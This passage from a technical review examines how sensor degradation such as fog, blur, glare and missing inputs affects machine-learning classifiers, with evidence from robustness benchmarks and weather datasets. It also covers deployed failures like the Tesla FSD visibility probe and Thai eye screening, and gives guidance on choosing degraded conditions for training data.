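The results depend on the reliability estimate, which commonly comes from either the signal itself or disagreement between sensors. Speckle in an image and missing LiDAR beams are visible in the signal, so a network can learn to recognise them. It can miss constant offsets and plausible stuck values, in which case the estimated variance stays low while the sensor is badly wrong. Disagreement between sensors does reveal an offset, but with only two sensors it doesn't show which one is at fault. Identifying the faulty one takes a third sensor with independent errors.

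The evidence for using a network's own confidence instead is poor. Dong and colleagues set a confidence threshold that let through 95% of a classifier's correct answers on the action task. Even with the best method, 67% of the wrong answers also passed. A system that weighted its streams by such confidence would often give a faulty stream nearly full influence.

Reliability weighting also depends on how the network was trained. When the reliability estimate gives a sensor a weight close to zero, the sensor is effectively removed, and a network that was never trained without it may do badly, as BEVFusion did when it lost its cameras. Training with sensors missing at random prepares the network for this.

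## Whether simulated degradation predicts performance in real bad conditions

Most of the evidence so far comes from clean recordings that a program degraded, which leaves open whether a classifier that copes with simulated fog or blur also copes with real fog or blur. In 2020, two groups tested image classifiers trained on ImageNet and reached opposite conclusions about this.

### New photographs and video frames

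Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a distribution shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Other natural shifts used pictures of objects in varied scenes, or neighbouring frames from videos.

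A network that is more accurate on ordinary photographs is usually more accurate on unusual ones too, so Taori and colleagues measured what a training method adds beyond that. They took 78 networks with ordinary training and fitted a curve β, which gives the accuracy to expect on the new test set for each accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a network *f* is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

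where acc<sub>1</sub> is its accuracy on the standard test and acc<sub>2</sub> its accuracy on the new one. If networks with 76% on the standard test usually reach 64% on the new one, a network that scores 76% and 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Among the networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Several networks did very well on corrupted images but gained almost nothing on ImageNetV2's new photographs. Only much larger training sets helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best network's accuracy fell 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected drop of 8.6, and another network, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than expected.

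### Real blurry photographs

For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected 1,000 photos with real blur by searching the photo site Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". They then compared each network's error rate on these photos with its average error rate on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
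|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise added | 62% | 56.9% |
| Ten times more labelled photographs | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |

The networks rank in almost the same order on simulated blur as on real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 across these seven versions and two others in the same comparison. But the gains are larger on simulated blur. DeepAugment with AugMix cut error by 20 points on simulated blur and 7 on real blur, while AugMix alone cut it by 11 and about 4.

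The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement with Taori and colleagues. The network that did best on real blur made slightly more errors on clean ImageNet pictures than the ordinary network (24.2% against 23.9%), so its gain on real blur can't come from higher general accuracy.

But Hendrycks and colleagues also found natural shifts on which augmentation made little difference. They trained networks to recognise the type of business from pictures of North American shopfronts. The error rate was 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on shopfronts in France, and with four kinds of augmentation the French error rate stayed between 55.4% and 59.3%. They call their results on real blur and on artistic pictures a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which seems too strong because blur is the only ordinary degradation they tested in both synthetic and real forms.

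### Whether similarity explains the disagreement

Mintun and colleagues suggested that both groups could be right. Gains from simulated alterations would carry over to real degradation if the network represents the two similarly, and would disappear otherwise. They showed this for pairs of artificial alterations but did not test it on real degradation.

Much of the evidence fits. The ImageNetV2 photographs are neither blurred nor noisy, so there is nothing in them for a corruption to resemble, while the Flickr pictures have a close artificial counterpart. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore tiny changes in the pixels, and consecutive video frames differ by small changes. On one set of video frames, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the curve. (They had lost so much ordinary accuracy, however, that the ResNet-50 versions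 still did 8.5 points worse on those frames than the same network without adversarial training.)

The results on drawings, toys and embroidery fit this pattern too. Training on ten times more labelled photographs from ImageNet's own source, which excluded artwork, lowered the error on these pictures only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Training a larger network first on a billion pictures from Instagram, which has a lot of artwork, lowered its error from 57.5% to 24.2%.

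Other results fit this pattern less well. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on the artistic pictures from 63.9% to 53.2%, although neither method imitates drawing or embroidery. Perhaps distorted textures resemble brushwork to a network, but this is an after-the-fact explanation with no measurement to support it. For clothes partly hidden behind other things, the obvious augmentation is to delete rectangles from the training pictures. This raised the score from 41.2 to 42.6, but repainting the pictures in the style of artworks raised it to 43.2. Both gains are small, and both methods also improved the score on ordinary pictures.

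A proper test would measure the distance between the simulated and the real degradation and check whether it predicts the gain. The minimal sample distance compares a clean picture with its altered version, so it can't be computed for a blurry Flickr photograph that has no clean version. Fog on roads offers a better chance of such a test, because researchers have simulated it from its physics and have also recorded real foggy streets along with clear views of the same places.

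### How to put fog into a clear picture

Fog does two things to light on its way to a camera. It scatters some of the light from an object out of the way, and it adds daylight scattered by the droplets. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use the standard formula for this:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + L\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta\,\ell(x)}.$$

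Here *R*(*x*) is the clear colour of pixel *x*, *I*(*x*) its colour in fog, *L* the colour of the fog, and *ℓ*(*x*) the distance to whatever the pixel shows. β sets the thickness of the fog and is unrelated to the curve above. The share *t* of the object's light that reaches the camera falls to 5% at a distance of 2.996/β, which meteorologists call the visibility. With a visibility of 150 metres, β is 0.02 per metre. The colour of a pixel showing a car 50 metres away is then 37% car and 63% fog. At 100 metres, the car's share is 14%.

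The formula needs the distance for every pixel, and this takes most of the work:

1. Two cameras side by side give a rough distance map, because near objects shift more between the two views than far ones. The map has errors and large holes.
2. A program divides the picture into about 2,000 small patches and fits a flat surface to the reliable distances in each. A patch with too few reliable distances gets the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour.
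3. The formula turns the distances into values of *t*, and a filter aligns these with the edges in the photograph, so that the fog doesn't spill over the outline of a car.
4. The program estimates *L* from the picture and mixes the colours.

The labels stay the same. Sakaridis and colleagues made 550 carefully chosen foggy pictures this way from Cityscapes, a large labelled collection of street scenes in good weather, and 20,000 more without detailed labels. The method assumes that the thickness of the fog and *L* are constant across the picture. The assumption about *L* generally holds only by day, because at night headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly.

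### How to put fog into laser measurements

For LiDAR, a program has to change distances as well as brightness. A LiDAR sends out a pulse and records the strength of the returning light over time, and the strongest echo gives the distance. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, work out what the echo from each clear-weather point would have been in fog. If the object is at distance *R*<sub>0</sub>, the returning power is

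$$P_{\text{fog}}(R) = e^{-2\alpha R_0}\,P_{\text{clear}}(R) + P_{\text{soft}}(R),$$

where α is the thickness of the fog, as β is for the camera. The exponent has a factor of 2 because the light crosses the fog twice. The second term is the echo from the droplets between the sensor and the object. It has no simple formula, so the program calculates it numerically.

In clear air, the strength of the object's echo falls with the square of the distance, so at 60 metres it is a quarter as strong as at 30 metres. With α at 0.03 per metre, a visibility of about 100 metres, it is a twenty-fourth as strong. The echo from the droplets comes mostly from fog close to the sensor and hardly depends on what is behind it. A near object's echo is stronger than the droplets' echo, so the point stays in place but gets dimmer. If the object is far away, the droplets' echo can be stronger, and the sensor then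 reports a point in mid-air near the car. The program compares the two peaks for every point and moves the point if the fog's peak is higher. It also randomly varies the distance, since otherwise all the false points would lie on a perfect circle.

The fog simulation by Hahner and colleagues reproduces a half circle of false points seen in real recordings. On a real foggy road with a hill on the left and open land on the right, the false points appeared only on the right, where no nearby object returned a stronger echo. An earlier simulation, designed to match measurements from a fog chamber, did not produce the half circle. Hahner and colleagues report that training on their simulated fog significantly improved several 3D object detectors in real fog.

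Snow is harder to imitate because it also changes the scene itself, which drawing flakes over a clear picture can't reproduce. When researchers trained separate networks to label road scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, the snow network scored lowest on roads and pavements, probably because snow cover makes the two look alike.

### Recording and labelling real bad weather

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides 4,006 real street pictures taken in fog, darkness, rain or snow, about 1,000 for each condition. The researchers drove around Switzerland for several days with a camera at the windscreen and chose pictures only from stretches where the conditions were intense. They drove every route again in clear daytime weather and matched the two drives by GPS, so each picture is paired with a clear view of the same place.

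The task is to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or traffic sign. Annotators first labelled only what they could recognise for certain in the bad-weather picture. They then used the clear view and the surrounding video to correct the labels and fill in the rest. They separately recorded the pixels whose labels changed between the two stages, because the picture alone was not enough to label them. Labelling took 3.3 hours per picture on average, and about 13,000 hours for the whole set.

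The clear view shows fixed things, such as a kerb under the snow, but not a pedestrian who was crossing in the fog on another day. For moving things, the labellers had only the foggy video. They left pixels that remained unclear unlabelled, and those pixels don't count in the score, so the test leaves out some of the places where visibility was worst. BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, has worse problems because its labelling was less careful. It used the same process in all weathers, which led to errors in its bad-weather labels. Only 1,346 of its 10,000 pixel-labelled pictures show any of the four conditions, and 23 show fog.

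The scores below are mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the area that both the network and the labellers assigned to the class, divided by the area that at least one of them did. The score is the average across classes, and 100 is perfect.

| Training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only (RefineNet) | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Simulated fog | 45.6 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 41.4 |
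| Simulated fog and real fog from Zurich | 51.2 | 32.0 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| 400 labelled ACDC pictures of the tested condition (RefineNet) | 63.6 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 62.5 |
| All 1,600 labelled ACDC training pictures (RefineNet) | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 |

Networks trained on clear-weather images do badly in bad conditions, even when they score well in clear weather. HRNet, a newer network than RefineNet, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes but only 35.3 over ACDC's four conditions, where RefineNet scored 43.7. After training on ACDC, HRNet reached 75.0 on those conditions and RefineNet 65.3. When HRNet trained on both collections, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad weather to the training set did not lower its clear-weather score.

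The network trained on simulated fog did no better on real fog than the one trained on clear weather. This counts against the similarity explanation, since the simulated fog follows the physics and looks convincing. It also conflicts with the 2017 paper on the fog formula, which reported significant gains on real fog, though that paper tested on only 101 pictures and ACDC deliberately favours thick fog. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, trained on 25,000 entirely computer-generated foggy scenes and report better results on real foggy streets around Zurich than earlier methods. Adding the earlier training data improved the results further. Simulated fog therefore seems to help on some real fog, but these results don't suggest that it can replace labelled recordings.

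### How much of the gain is due to the weather

Real training pictures raised RefineNet's score on fog by 17 points. Another of the ACDC experiments shows that such a gain can't all come from learning about fog. Sakaridis and colleagues trained the network DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time and tested it on the others. These are its scores on fog:

| Training data | Score on real fog |
|---|---|
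| Clear weather (Cityscapes) | 45.7 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 |

Training on pictures of rain raised the score by 19.5 points, compared with 23 for pictures of fog. Practice on rain may well help a network with fog, as fast and loud speech helped Lippmann's recogniser with other speaking styles. But the ACDC pictures also share a camera, a country and a team of labellers, all different from those of Cityscapes, so some of the gain could come from getting used to Swiss roads and a GoPro. The clear pictures in the 2021 release had no labels, so nobody could measure how well a Cityscapes network does on the same Swiss streets in sunshine. Without that measurement, we can't tell how much of the drop from Cityscapes to ACDC is due to the weather.

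Labels seem to matter. Eight methods adapted a clear-weather network to the ACDC pictures without using their labels. Six scored below the unadapted network's 38.0, and the best reached 45.7. Training on 100 labelled pictures, which took about 330 hours to label, gave 47.1.

All these scores come from networks of 2021 or earlier. Newer networks pretrained on web photographs have probably already seen real fog and snow, just as Li and colleagues argue they have seen ImageNet-C's corruptions. The scores of their clear-weather versions may therefore drop less in bad weather.

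### Cars in fog

In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) recorded clear and bad weather with the same vehicle, so the camera did not change between conditions. The vehicle carried cameras, LiDAR and radar over 10,000 kilometres in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. They labelled every hundredth moment of the recordings, which gave about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog and 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 metres).

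Even this long search found little extreme weather. Thick fog occurs in about 0.01% of typical driving in North America, according to figures the paper cites. With ten frames recorded per second and one in a hundred labelled, the 1,000 frames in dense fog represent less than three hours of driving. Neighbouring frames show much the same road and fog, so there are far fewer than 1,000 independent examples, and a difference of a point or two between detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

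Bijelic and colleagues judged this too little for training, so they trained only on clear-weather data and kept the bad-weather data for testing. The table shows average precision on cars of moderate difficulty, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as the detector finds more of the cars and falls with false alarms.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
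| LiDAR only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All sensors, combined at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All sensors, weighted by the information in each signal | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

The LiDAR detector lost more than half its score in dense fog, as expected from the physics of the echoes. Simply combining all the sensors worked worse there than using the camera alone, another case where input from a bad sensor degraded the results from a good one.

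Surprisingly, the camera scored higher in dense fog than in clear weather. Bijelic and colleagues attribute this to lighter traffic and larger gaps between vehicles in fog, which leave fewer cars hidden behind others. They attribute the radar's improvement to simpler scenes as well. A car that the fog hid completely may also have no label, in which case a detector isn't penalized for missing it. Training the camera detector on images that a generative network had redrawn as bad weather lowered its score in dense fog from 78.3 to 77.0, but there was hardly any loss in this test for such training to repair.

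A fog chamber removes this problem because the same scene can be recorded with and without fog. Bijelic and colleagues also recorded in one, under day and night lighting, at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres. They knew exactly how thick the fog was and could compare each sensor's signal with a clear recording. But the chamber is only 30 metres long, too short to show how a detector copes with a car 60 metres ahead.

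## Failures of deployed systems under degraded input

Fog, glare and dim rooms also affect deployed classifiers. Their failures show up in crash reports and missed appointments rather than test scores, and the cause is often hard to identify. The training data may have lacked the condition, the sensor may have captured too little for anyone to interpret, a check on input quality may have failed, or users may have expected too much of the system. More training data can improve coverage, but it can't recover information the sensor didn't capture.

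### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's camera-only driving assistant. It steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into FSD after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is the last step before the regulator either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles with FSD, whether or not they have a known fault.

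NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines Tesla's degradation detection system, which should warn the driver when the cameras can't see properly. Tesla introduced the system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the inquiry revealed further crashes in similar environments, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

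A late warning is of little use to a driver. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver approaching a stationary vehicle who reacts in 1.5 seconds covers 45 metres before braking, and hard braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64 metres. The alert therefore has to come at least 109 metres before the obstacle, a distance the car covers in 3.6 seconds at that speed.

News reports differ on the casualties. Just Auto reported one fatal crash and two injury crashes, while Electrek reported one death and one injury. The regulator's table lists nine crashes, two "injury incidents", one person injured and one killed. These figures agree if the fatal crash is counted as one of the two injury incidents.

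The detector is itself a classifier, and its task is difficult because poor visibility is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the cameras are badly impaired in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and that the detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so more than nine alerts in ten are false. A stricter threshold would give drivers fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. NHTSA raised the same trade-off in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, when it asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and how far those changes had reduced correct detections.

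NHTSA also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the detector's training, validation and test data contained. The answer would show whether missing coverage was part of the problem, which is unclear from NHTSA's public summaries. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer that question, though it may ask NHTSA to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the one on false detections. The inquiry was apparently still open in mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it in the present tense.

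Glare can hide a car from a camera in two ways. If the light saturates the sensor, the image contains no information about the car, and software can't recover it. If the sensor records the car but later processing washes it out, better software can recover it. Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss from glare. Judging by the name, it works on the sensor's raw signal. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the hardware that can use it. Even if Tesla's claim about glare is right, it doesn't cover thick fog, which scatters most of the light from a distant car before it reaches the lens.

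Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, as NHTSA reports it, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and probably would not have affected the other six.

NHTSA also considers it possible that drivers did not know that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asked Tesla why it had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and whether public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" were accurate.

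### The case for cameras alone

Tesla removed radar, arguing that adding a second sensor can make a system worse. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote to Electrek editor Fred Lambert that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. Lambert later published the private messages.

Removing a bad sensor can help, since radar produces ghost targets and a bad sensor can worsen the results from a good one. But removal is not the only remedy. Bijelic and colleagues built a detector that weights each sensor's signal by how much information it carries, and it outperformed the camera alone even in dense fog.

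Musk also conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that none existed when Tesla made the decision. Lambert replied that suitable radars were already available, and reports that Musk did not respond to that point.

Which side is right depends on how often each kind of error happens. A radar that reports nonexistent obstacles causes needless braking in clear weather, perhaps every day across a large fleet. Removing the radar ends those errors, but it also removes the only sensor that could contradict a blinded camera, so the software must judge visibility from the degraded images themselves. The two-sensor example suggests keeping even a poor sensor with a small weight, but this assumes designers can find the right weight for each condition.

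NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, but Electrek guesses from its title that it contains evidence that radar detects things cameras miss.

### What the crash count leaves out

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires the distance driven with FSD in glare, fog or dust. If that distance were 10 million miles, the rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles. If it were 500 million, the rate would be 0.018. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not in each kind of weather. The count is also small enough for chance to matter, since nine crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about four to 17 for the same amount of driving.

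There is also no control group. People crash in fog and low sun without driver assistance, so the useful comparison would be with unassisted drivers, or with similar cars that still use radar, on the same roads in the same conditions.

The count may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is looking at six more crashes that may be related. The count covers only crashes, so it leaves out incidents in which the driver took over in time. In June, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained to NHTSA of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's collection of safety data. On 18 November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) wrote about three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public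 can learn about these three crashes.

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody had established whether the flares and emergency lights impaired the cameras. Until investigators examine the car's data logs, it is unclear whether the cause was a perception failure, driver monitoring that missed a sleeping driver, or both.

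### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Tesla's detector apparently let too much bad input through. An eye-screening system in Thailand had the opposite problem and rejected too many photographs. Google had built its classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used it. Nurses used to email most photographs to a specialist and wait one to two weeks for a result, whereas the classifier could give one while the patient was still there.

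Google had trained its screening system on high-quality scans and set it to reject photographs below a certain quality. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to an MIT Technology Review article on the study (April 2020). Those patients were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or with a job that was difficult to leave. Nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected pictures. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the photographs had to be sent to a remote computer for processing. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

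Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, one in ten has disease that needs a specialist, and the system rejects a fifth of the photographs regardless of disease. The 200 patients whose photographs are rejected have to travel, and 180 of them don't need a specialist. The disease rate is invented, but the result hardly depends on it as long as most patients are healthy.

Refusing a poor photograph is safer than guessing, and the quality check worked as its designers intended. It was too strict, however, if the refused photographs still contained enough information to grade. Nurses believed that some of them showed no sign of disease, but Beede and colleagues found that the nurses' skill at reading such photographs varied and that most could not judge how severe the disease was, so their opinion is weak evidence. A better test would be to have specialists grade the refused photographs. Training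 on dim photographs should let the classifier grade the photographs that specialists can grade, while the rest would require a darker room or a second photograph.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 2,412 of these patients (31.5%), but that figure combines retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable photographs and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many were referred because of image quality. A system that may refuse inputs can raise its accuracy on the rest by refusing more of the difficult ones, so reports need to give both its accuracy and its refusal rate.

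### Hospital records and the timing of tests

A classifier can also fail when every reading is correct. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the circumstances of the order each predicted three-year survival. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of such records, the hour at which a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result.

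The review explains that staff routinely take blood and urine samples early in the morning, so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. When they take a sample at another time, it is often because they are worried about the patient. A normal result from midnight may therefore belong to a sicker person than a slightly abnormal one from six in the morning. This has misled researchers, who first attributed a daily rise and fall in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock, and later found that it came at least partly from staff testing the sickest patients more often.

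The number of tests a patient has had also indicates how sick they are. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) graded the health of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services, using the scale that anaesthetists use. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. A developer who keeps only patients with plenty of data, because their records look cleaner, will therefore train mostly on sick people and cover healthy people poorly.

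*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 blood measurements, which hospitals rarely take all at once. Doctors often order a test because they suspect a problem, so the developers ran control analyses to measure how much the pattern of testing contributed to the predictions.

Agniel and colleagues had data from a single year at two hospitals, so they could not test how a model that relies on the timing of blood tests would perform if doctors changed their ordering habits. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill. At first, 70% of the ill patients and 5% of the others have a blood test at night, and a model raises an alert for every night test. It raises 115 alerts, 70 of them for ill patients. Then the hospital spreads laboratory work around the clock, so that 40% of all patients, ill or not, have a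 night test. The model now raises 400 alerts, 40 of them for ill patients.

| | Alerts | Correct alerts | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ordering habits | 115 | 70 | 30 |
| New ordering habits | 400 | 40 | 60 |

The alerts are now no better than chance, although the patients and the laboratory's instruments are the same as before and a check on the readings would find nothing wrong. The share of patients with a night test jumps from 11.5% to 40%, and a hospital can monitor that share as a warning sign without waiting to see who falls ill. The model could cause such a change itself if its alerts prompt doctors to order more tests at night. A model that ignored when tests were done would avoid the problem, with the same trade-off as for the record of patients' medicines.

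### A target recogniser that was sure of its mistakes

An experimental US Air Force program failed in a test, not in service. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described the case in December 2021, in remarks covered by Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right 90% of the time.

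He blamed the training data, and missing coverage is the most plausible cause. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it's unclear from his account which change caused the failure. The second sensor's images may also have been sharp, and therefore unfamiliar to the program but not degraded.

This is an official's anecdote, not a published study. It leaves out how many targets the program was given, how often it had been right before the change, and whether 90% was its average confidence or something else. The type of missile is also uncertain, since Defense One reports surface-to-surface missiles and HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports surface-to-air ones.

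If the program's average confidence was 90%, about 90 in 100 of its answers should have been right, but only about 25 were. Sui and colleagues measured the same kind of overconfidence in vision-language models on corrupted images.

Broad training data is hard to collect for military image classifiers. A car company can photograph pedestrians from every angle and in all weather. According to Defense One, however, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce, and most existing military imagery is of the kinds that were useful on the battlefield. Researchers therefore increasingly train these classifiers on artificial pictures made from real ones, but they still need some real pictures from any new angle to test whether the artificial ones help.

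## How to decide which degraded conditions a training set should contain

NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in its detector's training data. To choose such numbers well, a developer first has to decide which conditions matter and how severe they can get. In a hypothetical example, a camera at a railway level crossing has to tell whether a vehicle, a person or nothing is on the track.

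### Listing conditions and faults

Logs are the natural place to start, because repair tickets, transmission errors, rejected pictures and weather records show which conditions occurred at the crossing, how often, and in what combinations. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and the lens is dirty 2% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.2% of the time. If lorries throw spray at the camera, so that half of the dirty hours fall in rain, they coincide 1% of the time.

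Logs also miss some conditions. A camera installed in May has no record of snow, and a stuck reading that nobody noticed left no repair ticket. To find the missing conditions, engineers can follow the signal from the object to the classifier and work out what could weaken it, add to it or interrupt it at each stage. For the crossing, the stages are the air, the lens, the camera chip, the cable and the software.

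EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes a similar exercise in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The developer defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system should work, as a list of parameters with a range for each. The parameters can include sensor properties, such as a camera's contrast or the blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Experts on the aircraft system and on machine learning then review the list.

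The domain can exclude conditions that occur in practice. For example, the crossing's designers might decide that the classifier need not work when visibility is below 50 metres, provided that something else keeps the barriers down in those conditions.

### How severe, and how many examples

Each condition needs a range of severities, from normal operation up to the point where the input no longer contains the answer. Physics can often be used to estimate that point roughly. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so an object changes a pixel by less than one level if less than about 1/256 of its light reaches the camera. The fog formula of Sakaridis and colleagues puts a car 50 metres away at this limit when visibility is about 27 metres. Averaging over many pixels can extend the limit a little, but an image taken in much thicker fog contains no information about the car for a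 classifier to learn from.

For sensor faults, the data sheet may help set the range of severities. If a gas sensor's gain drifts by up to 5% a year and a technician recalibrates it every three years, the training data should include gain errors up to about 15%. Drawing severities from the whole range is safer than using only the worst level, because mild damage sometimes does more harm than strong damage, as Saxena and colleagues found with frosted-glass blur.

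Rare conditions usually need more than their natural share. If dense fog makes up 0.01% of recordings, 100,000 random pictures contain about ten examples of it. The share can still be small, since a large network needs few similar examples. If training on degraded examples lowers the error by *g* points on degraded inputs and raises it by *c* points on clean ones, it lowers the total number of errors when degraded inputs make up more than

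$$\frac{c}{g+c}$$

of all inputs. The model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on six distortions gained about 30 points on them and lost 0.6 on clean pictures, so it comes out ahead if such distortions affect more than about 2% of inputs. The threshold is lower if errors in bad conditions are more dangerous than errors in good ones.

The mix of classes within each condition also matters. If all the foggy pictures come from early mornings when nobody is on the track, the classifier can learn that fog means an empty track.

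### Recording, simulating and labelling the condition

A program can reproduce a lost message or a stuck reading exactly, because only the numbers change. Weather is harder to imitate, as the ACDC results on simulated fog showed. It therefore makes sense to simulate sensor faults and spend the recording budget on conditions that change the scene or people's behaviour, such as snow on the ground or people raising their voices over an engine. EASA accepts altered and artificial data to fill gaps in a data set, but prefers real data for the test set.

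Every example should be stored with its device, recording session, light, weather, sensor state, clutter, severity of degradation, and whether the degradation is real or simulated. A weather station and the camera's status messages can supply much of this automatically. Adding it years later means looking at every picture again, and some faults would be missed because they leave no visible trace.

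### Counting combinations

Two degraded conditions together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In the two-sensor example, the lowest possible error rate is 1.3% when both sensors are clean, 2.0% when sensor B has added noise with a standard deviation of 2, 15.9% when sensor A is missing, and 32.7% when both faults occur. The two faults together raise the error rate by 31 percentage points, while their separate increases add up to about 15. Sensor A, when present, compensates for the noise in sensor B, so testing one fault at a time would not reveal the problem.

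Combinatorial coverage is a way of counting which combinations a data set contains. It comes from software testing, where most failures depend on an interaction between only a few parameters, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). Testers can therefore find many faults by trying every pair of values, without trying every full combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a data set *D* for combinations of *t* factors as

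$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|},$$

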